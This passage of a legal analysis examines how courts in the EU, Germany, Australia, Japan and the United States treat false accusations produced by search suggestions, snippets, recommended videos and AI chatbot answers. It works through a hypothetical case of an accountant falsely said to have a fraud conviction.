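This is close to the rule that Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied to search results in 2018, and the same doubts arise about extending it to text generated by a company's own model. Quill would have a good argument that the duty of accuracy applies to the company directly, even if the error is not obvious.

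In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The marketplace could not use the hosting safe harbour to avoid these duties.

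If a company can be responsible for data in a stranger's advertisement, a chatbot provider could hardly avoid responsibility for an answer that its own system generated. But *Russmedia* does not mean that companies must check every generated sentence in advance. The case was about a special category of sensitive data, which includes information about a person's sex life. The GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. A marketplace can also hold back an advertisement for checking far more easily than a chatbot can hold back every answer.

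The privacy group noyb tried to apply the duty of accuracy to a chatbot in March 2025, when it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model so that it would not produce such errors, and pay a fine. It also argued that a notice about possible mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The complaint presents only one side's case, but it shows that a person might ask for much more than the removal of a link.

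By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave this answer about Holmen, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model. It is unresolved whether a model contains personal data or only numbers from which it can produce such data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said that a language model doesn't store personal data, which would limit a person's rights mainly to the training data and the answers. The European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that this depends on the model. If Quill's rights cover only answers, a reliable filter may be enough, but if they cover the model too, she has a stronger argument for further training.

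Companies can't use this route, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The Munich judges rejected the publishers' GDPR claim for that reason. In Europe, a business harmed by an invented lawsuit, as Wolf River alleges it was, would have to rely on defamation or unfair competition law. A manager named in the answer could still complain about the statements concerning him. In the German autocomplete case, the founder and his company sued together, but today only the founder could use the GDPR.

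### What damages can do

Damages compensate the claimant for past harm and give the company a reason to prevent more, but they don't change the model. A company could pay Dora Quill and leave its system as it was, though that would be a considerable risk. Once a court has found the accusation false, the company can hardly deny knowing that it is. If a later answer repeats the false claim of a conviction, even an American public figure would have much stronger evidence of actual malice.

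Past awards over search engines have been small for a company of Google's size, and higher courts overturned several of them. They ranged from one euro in Paris, in a judgment that France's highest court quashed, to the A$200,000 that Trkulja received in Victoria. The Tokyo award was reversed after nine months. These awards are a weak guide to the value of a chatbot case, because most of the claimants were individuals suing over harm to their reputations. A business such as Wolf River may claim far more for lost contracts, though it has to prove the amount.

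Money also doesn't correct what readers already believe. A newspaper can print a correction, but it rarely knows who read the original. A chatbot company may have a record of every conversation, so in principle it could find the recruiter and tell him that Quill was never convicted. The GDPR already requires an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data to inform those to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot user counts as such a recipient, and whether it is acceptable to search other people's private conversations to find him. A short message to the recruiter could help Quill more than any of the awards if it arrived before the recruiter hired someone else.

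## One false statement tested in four forms

Maria Lind is another invented accountant, and nobody has accused her of anything before. A search engine starts suggesting "maria lind fraud" when someone types her name, because enough people have searched for the phrase. Under one result, it shows the snippet "Maria Lind ... convicted of fraud". The snippet comes from an accurate newspaper page that reports her new office and, further down, a man's conviction. The engine has cut the text in between. A video site recommends a stranger's video that accuses her of fraud. An AI system answers a question about her with "Yes, Maria Lind was convicted of fraud", which no web page states.

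On day 0 she complains to each company, identifies the output and encloses a certificate showing that she has no convictions. On day 14 all four outputs still appear. Two weeks is probably long enough for her to rely on the delay. The Munich publishers found much the same overview eight days after they complained, and the trial judge in *Defteros* allowed Google only a week.

### The position on day 14

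In Germany it matters that Lind is an individual. The GDPR protects individuals and in principle takes precedence over German personality rights, but it did not protect the companies in LG München I (2026). In the BGH's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2022), a man who had served his sentence for murdering three people in 1988 wanted Google to stop showing a magazine article from that year in searches for his name. The appeal judges applied the 2018 rule on obvious violations and rejected his claim. The BGH overturned their judgment because his claim could rest only on the GDPR's right to erasure. It also held that he did not have to pursue the magazine first.

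Lind would therefore probably use the GDPR against the snippet. It is less clear whether she would also have to use it against the suggestion and the generated answer, because the BGH's autocomplete ruling predates the GDPR and the Munich claimants were companies.

For the generated answer, she could also cite LG Hamburg (2025), the order over Grok's post about Campact. That order is weak support because the judges issued it without an oral hearing and xAI had submitted nothing on whether the claim was true.

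In the table, "firm" means a country's highest court has ruled on the same kind of output, or several appeal courts agree. "Weak" means a single trial court, an interim order or a case about a different kind of harm. "Open" means no court appears to have ruled on the question.

| Output | Germany | Australia | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Removal order likely. BGH, 2013. Firm, but older than the GDPR. | Liability likely. *Duffy*, 2017. Fairly firm on publication (state appeal court), less so on what a bare phrase means. | Doubtful. Tokyo High Court, 2014, reversed an order against Google. Weak: its reasons are unreported. | Claim likely to fail. *Obado*, 2014. Weak: one trial court. |
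| Snippet | Removal likely if the mix-up is plain. BGH, 2022, and EU Court of Justice, C-460/20. Firm for links, untested for a misleading cut. | Exempt by statute in New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory. Elsewhere liability likely: *Duffy*, fairly firm. | Removal possible. Supreme Court, 2017. Firm for true private facts, weak for false ones. | Open. *O'Kroley*, 2016, protected Google where the source had made the cut. |
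| Recommended video | Open for the recommendation. The site may lose its safe harbour for the video after notice (Digital Services Act, Article 6). | Open for the recommendation. *Defteros*, 2022, concerned an ordinary link. | Open. | Claim likely to fail. *M.P.*, 2025, and similar appeal rulings. Firm in those regions; *Anderson*, 2024, conflicts. |
| Generated answer | Injunction likely. LG München I, 2026. Weak: regional court, interim order, company claimants. | Open. The reasoning in *Duffy* favours Lind. | Open. The Supreme Court's 2017 reasoning suggests that the words are the provider's own. | Open. *Starbuck*, 2026, did not decide liability or Section 230. |

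Only the German entry for the suggestion is based on a ruling by a country's highest court about the same kind of output and the same kind of harm. The other entries for suggestions and snippets are based on lower-court rulings, or on rulings about a slightly different output or harm.

The German entry for the snippet depends on the snippet's wording. An ellipsis between "Maria Lind" and "convicted of fraud" leaves the reader little choice but to conclude that she was convicted. If the snippet merely showed her name near a report of somebody's conviction, her case might be harder to win. LG München I applied the rule that a court can prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and the reader is practically forced to infer it. That rule comes from personality rights, and a court applying the GDPR might simply ask whether the data about her is accurate.

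German and Japanese courts also take opposite views of whose speech a search result is. Japan's Supreme Court treats results as the search engine's own expression, which Google can set against Lind's interests. In 2022 the BGH held that a search engine can't rely on its own freedom of expression when it shows results, because its service doesn't aim to spread particular opinions. It can rely on its freedom to do business, and a court must also consider the newspaper's freedom of expression and the public's interest in finding the article. These interests don't help Google much with Lind's snippet, since the newspaper never accused her and readers gain nothing from the misleading cut.

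### Without a complaint

If Lind had not complained, most of the German entries would go against her, at least for the moment, though she could still send a complaint. The search engine would have no duty yet to act on the suggestion, and the video site would keep its safe harbour unless it knew about the video in some other way. She would probably have to ask for the snippet's removal before suing, as the claimant in the 2022 case had done. The entry for the generated answer would change from "likely" to "open", because LG München I did not decide whether a provider has to check an overview before anyone objects to it.

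In Australia, the search engine could rely on the defence of innocent dissemination for the suggestion and, outside the three exempt jurisdictions, for the snippet. Both entries would then favour the company. The outcome for the generated answer would remain uncertain. The lack of a complaint may make the least difference there, because the defence may not protect the originator of a statement.

The Japanese entries would probably stay the same, because the Supreme Court did not list a complaint among the factors to weigh. The American entries for the suggestion and the video wouldn't change either, since a company doesn't lose Section 230 protection by ignoring a complaint. Where Section 230 does not apply, Lind would lose useful evidence of negligence.

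### If the answer accurately quotes a false article

If a newspaper had wrongly reported that Lind was convicted, and the AI system quoted the sentence exactly, named the newspaper and linked to the article, this would affect only the generated answer. The American entry would change from "open" to "claim likely to fail", by analogy with snippets, though no appeals court has ruled on a quotation chosen by a language model.

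The German entry would become less certain, because the reasoning in LG Berlin II fits an attributed quotation much better than an invented conviction. Google has also tried to present the Munich case as narrow. *When AI commits character assassination* (Xpert.Digital, 2026) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors". If a higher court accepted that description, it could uphold the Munich order without making Google responsible for accurate quotations.

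Lind would still have a good chance of getting the quotation removed in Germany. She has sent a certificate that clearly shows the error, and that would be enough to have the link removed under the EU Court of Justice's ruling on inaccurate search results. It would be odd if Google had to remove the link but could keep quoting the sentence above it.

In Australia, quoting someone else's libel is generally no defence, so the provider might still be liable for the quotation. It would have a better argument for innocent dissemination, because someone else made the accusation first, but Lind's complaint would weaken that argument. In Japan, the provider could argue that it had relied on a reputable newspaper. Liability would remain an open question in both countries.

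### If there was a clear warning

Again, only the generated answer is affected, and no entry changes completely. *Walters* is the best authority for an American provider. But a stranger asking about Lind would know much less than Riehl did, and *Starbuck* left the issue for later.

In Germany, a clear warning would remove one of the Munich judges' reasons, which was that nothing in the overview indicated it was unreliable. They had other reasons, though, and a general warning is a poor response to a complaint about one particular sentence. The way a company presents its product also matters. The judges in LG Hamburg thought users would give Grok's statements special weight because Grok itself described them as based on facts. A disclaimer in small print is unlikely to cancel such a promise.

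### One reader or 10,000

Publication in Australia and the United States requires only one reader other than Lind, so the number of readers beyond that would not change any of those entries on publication. It mainly affects how much harm she can prove. One client who left after reading the accusation might help her claim more than thousands of strangers who read it.

Readers of a false answer are also harder to count than a video's viewers, because 10,000 people who ask about Lind may not all get the same text. In *Starbuck*, Adams cited a ruling that courts presume publication when an accusation appears in a circulated periodical. That presumption makes sense because every copy contains the same article, and it would be hard to justify for answers that vary.

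A German injunction depends more on the risk that the statement will appear again than on how many people have read it. The Munich publishers' emailed copies of the overviews and printout of a results page were enough to show that the texts had appeared. In Japan the number of readers could change the result for the snippet, because the Supreme Court considers how widely the information spreads. If only one person had read it, removal would be less likely, though a plainly false claim of a conviction should still weigh heavily in Lind's favour.

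### If Lind is a public figure

The main change would be in the United States, where Lind would have to prove actual malice for the generated answer, and for the snippet if Section 230 did not protect it. Both entries would stay open, but she would find it much harder to win. The two weeks of inaction could help her, since Adams noted that a refusal to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice. But silence is weaker evidence than a refusal, because it may only mean that nobody read the complaint. The entries for the suggestion and the video would not change, because Section 230 would probably defeat those claims before a court considered fault.

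In Germany, even a well-known person does not have to accept a false statement of fact. The Japanese test considers a claimant's position and influence, but those are reasons to let people read true facts about her, not false ones.

### If she prompted the answer herself

If Lind asked the question and only she received the answer, she has no defamation claim over it in the United States or Australia, because there was no publication. Both entries would change from "open" to "claim fails" for that answer. She could ask a colleague to repeat the search, but the company might then object that she had arranged the publication herself, much as Google argued that Starbuck had elicited some of the answers.

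The German entry would hardly change. Her own search is evidence that the system can produce the statement, and an injunction is meant to prevent it from doing so again. The GDPR's duty of accuracy doesn't depend on a second reader either. But she should immediately save a copy of the answer and the question she asked, since she may not get the same answer again. The question matters because an answer to "Write that Maria Lind was convicted of fraud" would be almost worthless as evidence of what other users see.

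### Mistakes in reading the decisions

The *Starbuck* ruling denied Google's attempt to have the case dismissed but did not decide whether Google was liable, so the American entry for generated text cannot read "liable". The 2018 *Trkulja* ruling also only let a case continue. Google was wrong to argue that Starbuck already had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. He will need evidence that strong to win, but he did not need it to start the case.

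Expert opinion can't settle an open entry either. Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, and they are probably right about an invented conviction, but a judge could still disagree.

A company is not necessarily liable from the start when a court classifies the words as its own, as the German autocomplete ruling shows. The Berlin ruling in Google's favour may not help it against Lind, who has no trade mark to protect.

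The entries in a row also describe different kinds of success. The German and Japanese ones are about removing the output, while the Australian and American ones are mainly about damages. Lind could win an injunction in Munich within months but receive no money, or win damages in an American court years later while the system was still generating the claim that she had been convicted.
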